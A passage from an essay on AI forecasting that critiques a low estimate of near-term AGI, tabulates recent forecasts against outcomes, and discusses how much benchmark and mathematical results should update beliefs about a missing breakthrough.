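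The essay first argued that language models would not lead to AGI, because they did well on tests by memorising, did badly when acting on their own and had brought little economic benefit, while scaling was running out of data and money. Earlier optimists had been wrong about self-driving cars and about AI replacing radiologists. The essay then argued that even if somebody found a new paradigm soon, it was unlikely to get from first conception to working AGI in so short a time.

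The first part has held up poorly. The author argued against language models on the grounds that they had produced no new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, but a year later they had solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. The points about learning from few examples and about reliability have held up better.

A reader gave a good reply to the second part, pointing out that in 2018 the whole language-model paradigm consisted of a paper or two. Seven years later it had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and reached the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author answered that language models still weren't AGI, so they didn't show that AGI could go from conception to completion in seven years. That is correct, but it shows only that nobody has yet built AGI in that time, and nobody has built it on any other timescale either.

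A forecaster would find it hard to get as low as 0.1% without being nearly certain at several steps. Suppose language models are certain to fail, and a new paradigm has to appear within two years to leave five years for development. The waiting-time rule gives an 18% chance that one appears by then. If only one new paradigm in ten could lead to AGI in time, the chance of AGI is 1.8%, which is still 18 times the 0.1% estimate.

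The author's own uncertainty is also a reason to doubt the number. If someone is 95% sure that the chance is below 0.1%, but thinks it would be 10% if they were wrong, that 5% possibility of error adds 0.5% by itself. The overall estimate must then be at least five times the stated limit. The same reasoning applies to anyone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by a particular year.

### What forecasters' records show

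Forecasters who study AI have lately made more mistakes in one direction than the other. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. These are some of the results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
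| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

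Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd expected faster progress than most, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

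He gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also read percentage scores too literally. On the curve these scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high score than it looks.

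The pattern is less uniform than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on one of computer security. Some forecasters expected too much, including Kokotajlo and others, who published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to 75%, and by August to 70–90%.

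Expert surveys have moved in the same direction as Todd's results. The dates that Sarma and colleagues cite for machines that outperform people at every task fell from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. The median for the full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. A change in wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, enough to make any single date unreliable. The shift between surveys is more meaningful because each milestone moved earlier. But a median can't show how many respondents changed their minds about whether an idea was missing and how many only expected the same obstacles to be overcome sooner.

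None of this directly tests whether superintelligence needs a missing breakthrough. Forecasters can predict a benchmark well for years if the present method keeps improving at that task, whether or not superintelligence requires something else. Revenue is even less direct evidence. The AI Futures Project once extrapolated from revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Sales could grow for several years of that period without the breakthrough, since customers pay for what AI can already do.

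How much a result should change a forecaster's mind depends on how much more likely it was under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on whether anything is missing. If fast progress on benchmarks had a 90% chance when nothing is missing and a 70% chance when something is, seeing it raises the probability that nothing is missing from 50% to only 56%. A result is much stronger evidence when a sceptic has named a task that AI probably couldn't do without the missing idea. Suppose AI had a 2% chance of solving a famous open problem by 2026 if a particular idea was missing, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. A solution by then would raise the probability that the idea isn't missing from 50% to 94%.

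The mathematical results are the most informative item in Todd's record because he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, and the gap turned out to be small. This is strong evidence that AI doesn't need a missing breakthrough to have new insights, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need one for continual learning.

Better forecasters may not help much with what remains. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (November 2026) reported that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still have to learn how this skill declines on less common questions, including conditional ones about what would follow if something else happened. "If present methods stall, how soon will somebody replace them?" is a conditional question, and language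 models have not yet stalled in a way that would let anyone score the answers.
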